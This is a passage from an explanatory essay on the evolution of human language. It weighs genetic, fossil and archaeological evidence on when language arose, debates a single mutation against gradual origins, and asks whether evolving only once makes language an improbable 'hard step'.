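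If NOVA1 mattered for language, it would favour a date after our line split from the Neanderthals. But mice can barely learn new sounds, so a change in their calls is weak evidence about language. A variant can also look more universal than it is. Geneticists had reported that 99.97 per cent of modern humans have a version of another gene, TKTL1, that seems to increase neuron production in the frontal lobe. Jakobsson and colleagues found that the Neanderthal version makes up 32 per cent of the copies in living Khoisan people and 27 per cent in the best ancient genomes in the study. They concluded that the modern version is unlikely to have been important for modern human thought. They also looked for protein changes that everyone they sampled shares and archaic humans lack, and found that the genes with these changes stood out for their role in the kidneys.

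The genetic changes that led to language may lie in how genes are regulated rather than in the proteins they encode. Most differences between people in language ability come from many variants with tiny effects, and much of evolution works by changing when and where genes are active. In 2025 a team at the University of Iowa studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after the human line split from that of chimpanzees, many of which help regulate genes. Variants in these stretches were associated with language ability but not with general cognitive ability. The variants associated with better language were more common in Neanderthals than in living people, which favours an early date for language. However, predictions that add up many small effects measured in living people become unreliable for populations as genetically distant as Neanderthals.

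Other evidence points to later changes. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* examined ten genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia and found signs of selection only after the split from archaic humans. But standard tests for selection detect recent sweeps much better than old ones. Geneticists can also work out from the decay of ancient DNA which genes were active in Neanderthals and Denisovans. Some of the genes whose activity differed from ours affect the face and voice, so our voices may have changed after the split even if the brain was ready for language earlier.

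Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) conclude from this mixture in *What enables human language* that language depends on several abilities with separate histories, including learning to make new sounds, building structured messages and wanting to share information. They consider an origin over hundreds of thousands of years, or perhaps millions, more plausible than one between 50,000 and 150,000 years ago. That is a reasonable reading of the genetics, but if the abilities arrived at different times, language may have no single date of origin other than when the last necessary ability appeared.

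### Throats and ears

The hyoid is a small U-shaped bone above the larynx that anchors muscles of the tongue and throat. In 1983 excavators at Kebara Cave in Israel found one from a Neanderthal who lived about 60,000 years ago, and its shape is almost identical to ours. A 2013 study found that its internal structure is also similar, which suggests that Neanderthals used it in a similar way. A hyoid from Ethiopia that is about 3.3 million years old, from a child of the species *Australopithecus afarensis*, looks like that of an African ape. The modern form therefore evolved between those dates. It is unclear whether it evolved for speech, because the same muscles help with swallowing.

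The shape of the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, led to a longer dispute. In 1971 Philip Lieberman and Edmund Crelin reconstructed a Neanderthal vocal tract and argued that it could not have produced the vowels in "see", "saw" and "sue". Louis-Jean Boë and colleagues later argued that it could have, and Bellmann and colleagues still describe Neanderthal speech as a central debate. A 2016 study of monkeys made the dispute less important. The biologist Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues filmed macaques with X-rays while they called, ate and made faces, and calculated which sounds the observed vocal tract shapes could make. The range was wide enough for a usable set of vowels. If a monkey's throat is good enough for speech, monkeys mainly lack the brain to control it, and a throat bone can't show when that control evolved.

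The evidence from hearing has a similar problem. In 2021 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues used scans of fossil skulls to make virtual models of Neanderthal ears, then calculated how well the ears would carry different frequencies to the inner ear. The range of frequencies they carried best was about as wide as in living people, and wider than in likely Neanderthal ancestors who lived at Sima de los Huesos in Spain about 430,000 years ago. A wider range can carry more information, especially in consonants. The team inferred that Neanderthals had a system of vocal communication as complex and efficient as human speech.

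The study's calculation is more convincing than the inference drawn from it. The range of hearing depends mainly on the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, and less on the parts in front of it that the study modelled. The ability to hear consonants also does not show that anyone was combining words. The anatomy removes an old reason to think Neanderthals could not speak, but it is little evidence that they did. Throats less suited to speech would not have ruled out language either, since people can have a full language in signs.

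### Pigments, beads and engravings

An engraved pattern or a string of beads may have a meaning that its makers had agreed on, as words do. For this reason many archaeologists treat such objects as signs of language. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, reviews the oldest examples:

- People in Kenya were using ochre, a red or yellow mineral pigment, by about 295,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were using it at least 200,000 years ago.
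- The oldest pierced shell beads are from North Africa and are at least 142,000 years old. In southern Africa beads appear 70,000 to 80,000 years ago.
- Cave paintings of animals in Indonesia are about 45,000 years old. Hand stencils in Spain may be more than 64,000 years old, which would make them the work of Neanderthals, but their age is in dispute.
- A single carved mussel shell from Java, by *Homo erectus*, is about half a million years old.

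The date a researcher gives for language depends largely on which of these objects they accept as evidence. The archaeologist Richard Klein discounts ochre and simple pierced shells, and so concludes that full language appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, along with undeniable art. Robert Berwick, Marc Hauser and Ian Tattersall accept earlier engravings and arrive at 100,000 years ago or somewhat less. All of them exclude even elaborate tools. *The mystery of language evolution* (Hauser, Yang and colleagues, 2014) argues that people can make complex stone tools without modern minds, and that nothing in a tool shows whether its maker had syntax. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* (Tattersall, 2019) argues that extinct humans could be intelligent in many ways, not all of which involved language.

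One objection is that symbolic objects don't imply language. Ochre works as camouflage, glue and insect repellent. A necklace may show that its wearer belongs to a group, which requires a shared convention but no grammar. Stibbard-Hawkes adds that children's understanding of symbols does not develop in parallel with their grammar. The linguist Rudolf Botha has traced the steps by which archaeologists infer language from such objects. Villa and Roebroeks (2014) draw on his work in *Neandertal Demise* to argue that this inference requires several assumptions that the objects can't support.

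The late dates also depend on inferring that people without symbolic objects had no language. Stibbard-Hawkes tested this inference using anthropologists' records of nearly everything made by three African foraging peoples, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. All three have myths, music, rituals and complex languages. Stibbard-Hawkes sorted 256 kinds of artefact by whether an outsider would recognise them as symbolic and whether any part would last in ordinary soil, ignoring materials obtained by trade, such as metal and plastic, because ancient foragers had none.

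Only seven of the remaining artefacts were both symbolic and durable: four from the G//ana, two from the Hadza and one from the Mbuti. The estimated chance that a symbolic artefact would leave a lasting trace was 6 per cent for the Mbuti, 13 per cent for the Hadza and 34 per cent for the G//ana. Most of the lasting evidence was ostrich eggshell, so people who lived where there were no ostriches, or who preferred wood and bark, could look as if they had no symbols.

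The absence of such objects is still some evidence. Stibbard-Hawkes counted the kinds of object people made, not how many of each, and a group that wore eggshell beads every day for thousands of years would leave some behind. A lack of beads across a whole continent for 100,000 years is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than a lack at one site, which means very little. But it is weak evidence about language, because small populations, frequent moves or fashion could equally explain it. In *Revising the null model in language evolution research*, Kuleshova, Pleyer and colleagues (2025) propose reversing the usual starting point and assuming that extinct humans were ready for language unless something shows otherwise.

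Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, interpret the same archaeological record very differently because they count tools and other practical skills as evidence. Neanderthals mined stone, extracted pitch with fire to glue tools to handles, and hunted mammoth. Making one of their stone tools takes about fifty steps, with smaller tasks nested inside larger ones, and modern people need months to learn it. Making such tools also activates Broca's area, a brain region important for language. This evidence hints that Neanderthals had language, but people can learn a craft largely by watching and copying, and the overlap in the brain may mean only that language uses an older ability to plan actions.

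### The estimates side by side

Dediu and Levinson combined evidence of this kind with the genes and anatomy that Neanderthals share with us, and concluded that our common ancestor, about half a million years ago, already had something like modern language. The linguist Daniel Everett's estimate is earlier, at 1.5 million years ago. Language Log's *The origin of human language* presents it alongside that of Miyagawa and colleagues. Everett holds that people learn language with general abilities rather than a special instinct, and that *Homo erectus* already had the necessary body and mind.

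| Date of language | Who proposes it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 40,000 years ago | Klein | People with full language would have left undeniable art |
| About 100,000 years ago or less | Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall | Symbolic objects appear soon after language |
| At least 135,000 years ago | Miyagawa and colleagues | A universal capacity must be older than the first population split |
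| At least 240,000 years ago | The same argument with the split date of Jakobsson and colleagues | As above, and the split really was that old |
| About 500,000 years ago | Dediu and Levinson | Neanderthal skills, genes and anatomy are enough to infer language |
| About 1.5 million years ago | Everett | General intelligence is enough for language |

The first two estimates are the least secure because they depend on objects, and people could have had language without making those objects. The genetic argument also counts against them as dates for the capacity for language. The last estimate depends on a theory of what language requires, and people who think language needs a specialised brain will not accept it. The evidence does little to narrow down a date between about 135,000 and 500,000 years ago, but ancient DNA has made the older half of that range easier to defend.

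### What the date decides

None of these dates changes the estimates of how many hard steps there were, because even 1.5 million years is only about 0.03 per cent of the time that Earth has been habitable. An earlier date does slightly strengthen Hanson's objection that language came too soon after large brains to be a hard step. If brains were ready three million years ago, language appeared 2.9 million years later on a late date and 1.5 million years later on Everett's. The chance of a hard step happening that quickly was about 0.3 per cent in the first case and about 0.15 per cent in the second.

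The date when language appeared matters because it affects which humans could have had it. If language is half a million years old, Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans could all have inherited it from their common ancestor. If it arose only in our species, Neanderthals never developed it, despite living for hundreds of thousands of years with brains as large as ours. That would be some evidence that language does not follow easily from a large brain.

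The date also limits how language could have evolved. If language began after *Homo sapiens* appeared, about 230,000 years ago, and before a population split 135,000 years ago, it had about 3,300 generations to evolve, at 29 years per generation. That short time is one reason people who think language came from a single mutation prefer a late date. If language instead evolved between the split from chimpanzees and half a million years ago, it had about 190,000 generations.

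## Whether language arose in one mutation or by many small changes

If language had only about 3,300 generations to evolve, one useful mutation had ample time to spread through a small population, but dozens in succession apparently did not. Noam Chomsky and several colleagues conclude that the core of language appeared abruptly, perhaps through one mutation. This is called the saltational account, from the Latin for "leap". Gradualists hold that language grew through many small changes in genes, culture or both.

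How suddenly language arose is a separate question from how improbable its origin was. The saltational account therefore doesn't by itself show that language was a hard step, even though a single mutation sounds less likely than many small changes.

### Why Merge might be all or nothing

Every sentence has a whole number of words, and there is no longest sentence. To explain this, Berwick and Chomsky (2010), in *The Biolinguistic Program*, propose that the mind has a store of word-like items, usually 30,000 to 50,000, and a procedure for combining items that can also be applied to its own results. The simplest such procedure is Merge, which takes two items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y} without changing either. In an example from *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), Merge joins "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, then joins "ate" to the result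 to form {ate, {the, apples}}.

Merge also accounts for displacement, an odd feature of human languages. In "guess what boys eat", people say "what" near the start but understand it as the thing eaten. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}}. It can then join this set to "what", an item the set already contains, to form {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers normally pronounce only the first "what", which saves them effort but leaves listeners to work out where the missing word belongs. Berwick and Chomsky take this as evidence that language evolved as an instrument of thought and that people later used it to communicate.

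They also argue that no simpler language could have come before the full one, because getting from seven-word sentences to sentences of any length takes the same recursive procedure as getting there from nothing. They think the simplest assumption is that a minor mutation suddenly produced Merge. Small genetic changes can have large effects. For example, some stickleback fish have spines on the pelvis and others have none because of a mutation in a genetic switch about 10,000 years ago. Bolhuis and colleagues add that children from any population can learn any language, which suggests that the capacity has not changed much since it appeared. They describe its origin as a "single, rapid, emergent event".

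This account depends on thought having come before speech. A lone mutant who could speak would have had nobody to talk to (the start-up problem), but one who could plan and reflect better would have benefited at once. In *The language capacity* (Chomsky, 2016), a small rewiring of the brain gives one person this advantage, the trait spreads through a small community, and only then do people have a reason to find a way to express their thoughts aloud. Ian Tattersall also believes in a sudden origin, but in *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* he finds this two-stage sequence oddly elaborate for a theory that emphasizes simplicity.

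In a review of Berwick and Chomsky's book *Why Only Us*, Hauser (2016) counted at least five premises that a reader has to accept:

- Merge is the essence of language.
- No other animal has it.
- No extinct human species had it.
- It is simple enough to have evolved quickly, perhaps by mutation.
- Nobody can have half of it, so there was no simpler early language.

Someone who accepts all five still has to explain where the word-like items came from. Chomsky calls their origin a mystery and says there is very little to say about it.

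### Turning Merge into a hard step

One minor mutation doesn't sound like an event that would take billions of years on most planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get a hard step from the saltational account by replacing that mutation with a set of variants that are useless until all of them are present. Natural selection can't favour a variant that does nothing, so the set would have had to come together through genetic drift, the random change in how common variants are from one generation to the next.

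Suppose *N* places in the genome are relevant, each has two possible variants, and drift is equally likely to leave the population with either. The chance of ending up with the right variant in all *N* places is then 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, or about one in 1.1 trillion for 40 places.

To turn these odds into a waiting time, we need to know how often evolution gets to try. Drift takes about four generations per member of the population to settle which variant everyone has. In a population of 10,000 with 29 years per generation, that is about 1.2 million years. If every such period gave a completely fresh draw, the average waits would be:

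| Neutral variants needed | Chance per draw | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 37 million years |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 4.8 billion years |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1.2 trillion years |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> years |

So a dozen neutral variants would be enough to make language a hard step, since the average wait would be about as long as Earth stays habitable. Assuming a fresh draw every 1.2 million years also makes the estimated wait too short, because once everyone has the same variant at some position in the genome, drift can't change it until a new mutation occurs there. An individual might by chance have the whole combination much earlier, but sexual reproduction would break it up in the children.

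However, nobody has identified such a set of variants, and the waits are long only if each variant is useless without the others. If each one helps a little, selection keeps it when it appears, and the waits for the variants add up instead of multiplying.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the point with proteins. A chain of 300 units could fold into more than 10<sup>285</sup> shapes, so finding the right one by random search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins mostly fold in seconds, because evolution has produced chains that are guided towards their final shape. Natural selection could not provide such guidance before life began, so random search is a serious worry for the origin of life. By the time language arose, selection had been at work for billions of years, and it could have built language in small steps if part of a language was useful.

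### Gradual routes to language

The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom set out the classic gradualist case in 1990. Tattersall quotes its conditions in a review for The New York Review of Books. Language must have developed from nothing to its modern form in a series of steps, each small enough for one mutation or one reshuffling of genes to produce. Every detail of grammar that selection is supposed to explain must have helped the people who used it to reproduce. And there must have been enough time, and enough genetic difference between us and our ape-like ancestors, for these changes.

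Many gradualists think there was a protolanguage, an early system of words with little or no grammar. *The precedence of syntax in the rapid emergence of human language* (2015), which argues against the idea, traces it to the linguists Derek Bickerton and Ray Jackendoff, among others. In a protolanguage, someone who could say only "lion" and "river" could still warn the group, who would work out the connection. A fixed word order would then help show who did what to whom, and putting one phrase inside another would let people report what someone else had seen.

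This also weakens the argument that there is nothing between seven words and infinity. Every sentence people say is finite, and most of the practical benefit of embedding comes from the first level or two. So even if recursion arrived all at once, it may have modestly improved a language that already worked.

Planer and Sterelny, in *The Firelight Niche*, describe a series of increasingly rich protolanguages over the past two million years. They think the early ones relied mainly on gesture, and that fire helped cause the change to speech. On a diet of raw food, *Homo erectus* would have had to eat for an estimated nine hours a day, and regular cooking would have cut this to less than three. Fire also lengthened the day by up to four hours in the tropics. People spent that extra time close together, in light too dim for signing to work well. By then, Planer and Sterelny suggest, laughter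 and wordless singing had already given people better control of their voices.

In *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, a direct reply to Bolhuis and colleagues, Lieberman (2015) argues that language evolved over millions of years, mainly for communication.

Cultural evolution may also have shaped much of language. Each generation learns its language from the previous one, and features that are hard to learn or use tend to disappear. Languages can therefore adapt to human brains without the brains changing. Languages also change much faster than genes. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (2012) reports simulations in which genes specialised for particular features of language could not keep up with these changes. In one set, the rate of language change began at zero and rose steadily over 2,000 generations. Genes that matched the language were advantageous while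 it was stable, but variants that favoured no particular feature became more common as it changed faster.

If that is right, many detailed rules of grammar have no genes of their own, so a theory of language origins has fewer genetic changes to explain. Something as general as Merge, which is the same in every language if Chomsky is right, could still have a genetic basis.

### Whether an indivisible operation needs an indivisible origin

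The fact that a finished structure needs all its parts doesn't show that they all appeared at the same time. Tattersall compares language to an arch, which can't stand until the last stone is in place, but masons build arches on temporary wooden frames and remove them afterwards.

In *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019), Martins and Boeckx make a similar objection to the argument from Merge. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Merge describes what the mind computes, so the fact that it can't be divided at that level doesn't show how many neural circuits or genes it needs. Half-counting and half-walking on two legs are equally hard to imagine, yet nobody infers that counting or walking on two legs came from one mutation. Martins and Boeckx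 add that they know of no new behaviour, in any species, that came from a single mutation.

They also question whether Merge is a single operation. External Merge joins two separate items, as in {the, book}. Internal Merge joins a set to something already inside it, as when "what" moves to the front of a question. They link external Merge to sentences such as "the cat the dog chased escaped", where the connection between "dog" and "chased" sits inside the one between "cat" and "escaped". They link internal Merge to sentences in which such connections cross, as some do in Swiss German. Crossed connections take more memory to follow, so external Merge might have evolved first and internal Merge thousands of years later.

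Berwick and Chomsky responded in *All or nothing* (2019), published in the same journal on the same day. They point out that external and internal Merge are both just Merge with an added condition. External Merge requires the two items to be separate, and internal Merge requires one to contain the other. Plain Merge is simpler than either, so a history that starts with the two special cases needs a further step to reach the general one. They add that internal Merge also produces nested connections, even in "where are you going". Martins and Boeckx also rely on a ranking of grammars that applies to strings of symbols in a fixed order, but the sets that Merge forms have no order.

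These replies seriously weaken the two-step history, but Martins and Boeckx had offered it only as an illustration and said they weren't claiming that there were exactly two steps. The two sides agree on the main issue. Berwick and Chomsky accept that it is a fallacy to infer how many evolutionary steps an operation took from its formal simplicity. They also accept that many steps came before Merge, but they still hold that Merge itself appeared in one step, arguing that nobody has given a good reason to divide it.

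Others have tried to give such a reason. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) argues that "Merge" just means "combine", and that joining items in pairs, doing so repeatedly and moving phrases are separate properties that linguists have grouped under one word. An animal that could combine two calls into a unit, but not combine the result again, would be a living example of an intermediate stage. Toshitaka Suzuki and a colleague reported this ability, which they call Core-Merge, in the Japanese tit, a songbird. Beckers, Huybregts and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations*, reply that the experiment didn't demonstrate this ability and that differences in the birds' responsiveness can explain the results.

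### One large mutation or several moderate ones

Berwick and Chomsky also preferred a single mutation because they thought there was too little time for several. To test this, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, accepted the single-mutation theory's assumptions and worked out their consequences.

They assumed a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population (roughly, the number of people who breed) of at most 15,000. Carriers of a mutation have on average 1 + *s* times as many children as other people, where *s* is at most 1, so a mutation can at most double the number. One copy of the mutation gives the full benefit, since half-Merge is supposed to be impossible. The benefit also doesn't depend on how many other people have the mutation, since Merge is supposed to have been useful for private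 thought.

A mutation has to arise and then spread to everyone. Even a useful one usually disappears, because its first few carriers may happen to have no surviving children. For one new mutant in a population of *N* people, the chance of spreading to everyone is approximately

(1 − e<sup>−2*s*/(2+*s*)</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−4*Ns*/(2+*s*)</sup>)

The denominator is almost exactly 1 unless *s* is tiny. The chance is about 49 per cent for *s* = 1, 9 per cent for *s* = 0.1 and 1 per cent for *s* = 0.01, so this part of the calculation favours a single large mutation.

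The chance that the mutation arises points the other way. De Boer and colleagues took a result from the geneticist H. Allen Orr, who argued that among useful mutations, the larger the benefit, the rarer the mutation. The probability density of a benefit of size *s* is

(1/*E*) e<sup>−*s*/*E*</sup>

where *E* is the expected difference in fitness between the best and second-best mutations available. They estimated *E* from measurements on a virus, which gave values between 1/53 and 1/37, and then used 1/30 to avoid being unfair to large mutations. With that value, about 5 per cent of useful mutations have a benefit of more than 0.1, and only about one in ten trillion has a benefit of more than 1.

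De Boer and colleagues then combined the two formulas and simulated a population of 1,500, adding up the benefits of mutations that arose and spread, until the total reached 1. One mutation was exceedingly unlikely to be enough. Nearly every run included at least one mutation with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4. The formulas imply an average benefit of about 0.065 per successful mutation, so reaching the total takes around 16 of them. Several can spread at the same time, so a short window doesn't rule out this many. The researchers conclude that a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects is the most likely history, and that population genetics doesn't independently support the idea of a single mutation.

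The weakest part of the model is its use of a virus to estimate the distribution of beneficial mutations in humans. The model also assumes that the total benefit can build up from smaller benefits, which saltationists deny in the case of Merge. So it answers the argument that there was too little time for many small changes, but it doesn't show that Merge evolved in stages.

The single-mutation account can also avoid the one-in-ten-trillion figure, because an operation can be indivisible without doubling the number of children its first carriers have. If the first people with Merge had only 5 per cent more children, about a fifth of useful mutations would have a benefit at least that large. The mutation would have a 5 per cent chance of spreading. If it spread, it would take roughly 200 generations, or 6,000 years, to become the more common version in a population of 10,000. This version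 is more defensible than the one de Boer and colleagues tested, but it explains the sudden flowering of human culture less well.

One result in the model favours the saltationists. A mutation is much less likely to spread if it is useful only when other people have it too, because its first carriers gain almost nothing. This may be a problem for a gene that helps people communicate, but not for one that helps them think. Gradualists can reply that the mutation need not come before the language. If a group already uses a simple protolanguage, a child with a variant that makes the protolanguage easier to learn benefits immediately, even if nobody else has the variant.

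### A biocultural account

Arnon and colleagues build their framework on this kind of interaction between genes and culture. When people use a more complex system of communication, those who learn it well have an advantage. As better learners become more common, the system can become more complex still. Arnon and colleagues argue that the idea of a single cause for language, such as one mutation, is untenable in light of modern biology.

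Language combines several abilities that have separate evolutionary histories. One of them, the ability to learn new sounds, also evolved in some birds, bats, seals, elephants and whales, though our closest relatives have little of it. Similar genes are sometimes involved in different species. When researchers reduced the activity of the bird version of FOXP2 in part of the brain of young zebra finches, the birds had trouble learning their songs.

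They study linguistic structure using evidence from new sign languages, laboratory experiments on how languages change as people pass them on, and research on other animals. No child develops a fully structured language alone. Structure builds up over generations as people learn from and talk to each other. Some or all of the abilities this takes may exist in other species, with only the combination unique to humans. Their third case is the urge to share information, which is strong in humans and rare in other animals.

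Computer models suggest that genes may need to specify very little about language. In some, each simulated learner has a slight preference for certain kinds of language and learns from the previous learner's output. Over many generations, the slight preference has the same effect on the language as a strict rule would. Genes for a strict rule then bring no extra benefit, so if maintaining them reduces fitness, evolution should leave people with weak preferences. This is a good reason not to infer a specialised grammar gene from similarities between languages.

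The framework is less specific than the saltational account and so harder to refute, since almost any finding about genes, birds or sign languages fits somewhere in it. Arnon and colleagues present it as a way of organising research and say they aren't advocating a particular theory. Still, it fits the genetic evidence better than the hypothesis of a single recent mutation does.

### Which account needs improbability

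A sudden origin doesn't have to be improbable. Suppose one specific change to one letter of DNA was enough to produce Merge. Each letter mutates about once in 80 million copies, and a population of 10,000 carries 20,000 copies, so the change would appear about once every 4,000 generations. If it gave its carriers 5 per cent more children, it would take about 2.5 million years on average to arise and spread. That is about a two-thousandth of the time Earth stays habitable, far too short for this to count as a hard step.

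Other versions of the saltational account don't require a special mutation. Berwick and Chomsky allow that Merge may have been an automatic result of larger brains. Tattersall thinks the brain was ready for language long before anyone used it, and that people, probably children at first, then invented it. He points out that ancestral birds had feathers for millions of years before they flew, and that deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language once a school brought them together in the 1970s. *The precedence of syntax in the rapid emergence of human language* proposes that language emerged quickly when two existing systems, one like birdsong and one like monkey alarm calls, became linked. If any step was improbable on these accounts, it was whatever produced a brain ready for language.

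Of the accounts in which language arose suddenly, only the one with many neutral variants makes language itself extremely improbable, and it has the least supporting evidence.

A gradual origin of language does not require an improbable mutation, but it does require conditions in which each stage was useful for long enough to lead to the next, and such conditions may be rare. In Planer and Sterelny's account, the move to speech depended on fire, and they doubt that people could have controlled fire without already having made significant progress towards language. A species that never handles fire, or whose members have no reason to tell each other the truth, might have every mutation it needs and still not develop a language. If language evolved gradually and was still a hard step, the difficulty probably lay in how our ancestors lived, especially in how much they cooperated.

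## Whether evolving only once makes language improbable

Neither the saltational nor the gradualist account shows how often language would arise on planets like ours. A simpler argument depends only on how many times language evolved, which seems to be once. Biologists generally consider a trait that evolved only once, called an evolutionary singularity, to be improbable. They also take repeated evolution as evidence that a trait is likely to evolve. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable".

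Barrow and Tipler's criteria for a hard step depend on the same inference. They required the trait to involve many genes, so that any lineage that lost it would keep traces of it. But this safeguard fails if the lineage dies out, because no descendants remain to carry the traces.

Because of the observation selection effect, we can learn little from the first origin of language about how easily it evolves, but we could learn more from a second. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence in traits that evolved more than once or outside the human line. Language has no known second origin. This is strong evidence that language was improbable only if an easily evolved language would have appeared again by now and we would know about it. Mills and colleagues give two reasons to doubt these conditions. The first lineage to evolve a trait may keep others from evolving it, and other cases may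 have vanished from the record.

### Whether the first speakers shut out the rest

Bacteria evolved ways of growing on light at least twice, once using chlorophyll and once using the pigment retinal. One system gets more out of each unit of light and the other more out of each unit of protein, so they do best under different conditions and leave little room for a third. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) argues that growth on light evolved so rarely because of this competition, not because it was very difficult to evolve. Biologists call it a priority effect when the first lineage to arrive fills the niche and keeps others out.

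Humans may have had the same effect on other intelligent species. Shulman and Bostrom write that we have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other human species, and that we occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If technological species usually do this, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet, even where intelligence evolves easily. However, researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals, the best-known example, to extinction.

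A priority effect can't explain the whole pattern, because it begins only when the first lineage arrives. It may explain why no other ape has started talking in the past 100,000 years, but not why no ape or whale was talking ten million years ago. It is also strongest between species that compete, and Stone Age hunters had little influence on dolphins.

### Whether other languages have disappeared

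In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared the ages of innovations that seem to have evolved once with those that evolved repeatedly. The seemingly unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old. This makes sense if evidence of other cases disappears with time, but there would be no obvious reason for it if uniqueness always reflected difficulty.

Vermeij also found that the other cases could easily disappear. Among the groups of species that had each evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a tooth that some marine snails use in hunting, 50 to 75 per cent of those with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and small groups die out easily.

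Mills and colleagues illustrate this with the structures in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. These descend from a bacterium that began living inside a larger cell more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated the event as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of three species of *Paulinella* with these structures, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

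Language evolved too recently to have lost a billion years of evidence, but it leaves no fossils, and only one species survives from the small group of humans and their extinct relatives. If language had also evolved separately in one of the others, it would have left no trace. Neanderthals are the obvious candidate, since their throats and ears don't rule out speech. If they did speak, they may have inherited language from our common ancestor, which would mean one known origin, or the two lines may have developed it separately after they split, which would mean two. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these cases.

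Even two origins among close relatives would show only that language evolved easily in animals that already had large brains, tools and a long history of living in groups. The improbable step could have happened earlier, in an ancestor they shared. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about eyes. All eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and eyes in very different animals depend on some of the same regulatory genes. These proteins and genes existed before the lineages separated, so the many origins of eyes don't show that the proteins and genes themselves were easy to evolve.

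If a much older animal had language but made no tools, its language would have left no direct sign. Mills and colleagues add that even an industrial civilisation might be hard to recognise after hundreds of millions of years. However, fossil skulls show how large brains were. The dinosaurs with the largest brains for their body size were roughly comparable to ostriches and chickens on that measure. Unless language is possible without a large brain, lost languages are plausible among extinct humans but not among dinosaurs.

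### How long a second language has had to appear

Even if nothing had blocked or erased a second origin of language, there has been very little time for one. Suppose that language arises somewhere on Earth at a constant average rate, and that it first arose between 0.2 and 2 million years ago. The chance of no second origin in a period *t* is then e<sup>−*t*/*w*</sup>, where *w* is the average wait for an origin.

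| Average wait for language, anywhere on Earth | No second origin in 0.2 million years | No second origin in 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 82% | 14% |
| 10 million years | 98% | 82% |
| 50 million years | 99.6% | 96% |
| 1 billion years | 99.98% | 99.8% |

If the average wait for language were 50 million years, about 1 per cent of the time Earth stays habitable, language would be nowhere near a hard step. We would still expect to find only one case at least 96 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent if language were almost impossible. The absence of a second case therefore raises the odds that language is almost impossible, relative to a 50-million-year wait, by a factor of at most 1.04. It counts much only against the idea that language arises every million years or so, which few people believe.

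The period before humans spoke is more informative, because other animals had large brains for much longer. Dolphins and their close relatives have had them for about 15 million years and elephants for at least 8 million. Apes have had fairly large brains for perhaps 15 million, though that date is less certain. Added together, that is about 38 million years, and only the human line is known to have developed language.

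| Average wait for language in one large-brained lineage | No language in 38 million years (all three) | No language in 15 million years (dolphins alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million years | 0.0003% | 0.7% |
| 10 million years | 2% | 22% |
| 50 million years | 47% | 74% |
| 1 billion years | 96% | 98.5% |

The absence of language in dolphins is more reliable evidence about how improbable language is than its absence in other apes. If an ape had acquired language ten million years ago, its descendants might have developed technology and taken over the planet, and we would not exist. So we might see no earlier ape with language even if language evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom compare this problem to estimating the frequency of disasters that would have wiped out humanity. Dolphins would probably not have displaced our ancestors even if they had language, because they have no hands for making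 tools.

These figures are good evidence that a large brain does not usually lead to language within a few million years. They are much weaker evidence on whether the average wait is 50 million years or a billion, since the dolphin record is only 1.3 times as likely if the wait is a billion years as if it is 50 million. An average wait of 50 million years per lineage would not make language a hard step, especially since several large-brained lineages are usually alive at once.

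The calculation also assumes that dolphins were as likely as early humans to develop language. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes research in which distant lineages were less likely than close ones to evolve the same trait through the same genes. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (2026) explains more generally that selection can only work with the body and behaviour a species already has, so lineages that began differently tend to solve the same problem differently. The fact that dolphins have not developed language in fifteen million years may therefore be better evidence about dolphins than about apes.

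### What other animals do with signals

The best way to find out how close other species have come to language is to look for the separate abilities it requires. Researchers have recently concentrated on compositionality, which means that the meaning of an expression follows from its parts and how they are combined. In its simplest form, the meanings of the parts add together, so a "blond dancer" is someone who is blond and a dancer. In the more demanding form, one part changes the meaning of another, so a "bad dancer" is someone who dances badly, not a bad person who dances.

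*Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) reported both forms of compositionality in bonobos, one of our two closest living relatives. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet spent five months in the Democratic Republic of the Congo making about 700 recordings and noting some 300 details for each, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The team then mapped the calls, placing those used in similar circumstances close together, and compared the position of each two-call combination with the positions of its parts.

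Four bonobo call combinations seemed compositional, three of them in the stricter sense. Bonobos use a peep to coordinate activities and a whistle to keep the group together, but they combine a peep with a following whistle in tense moments such as dominance displays. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language*, Townsend argues that our ancestors already used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago.

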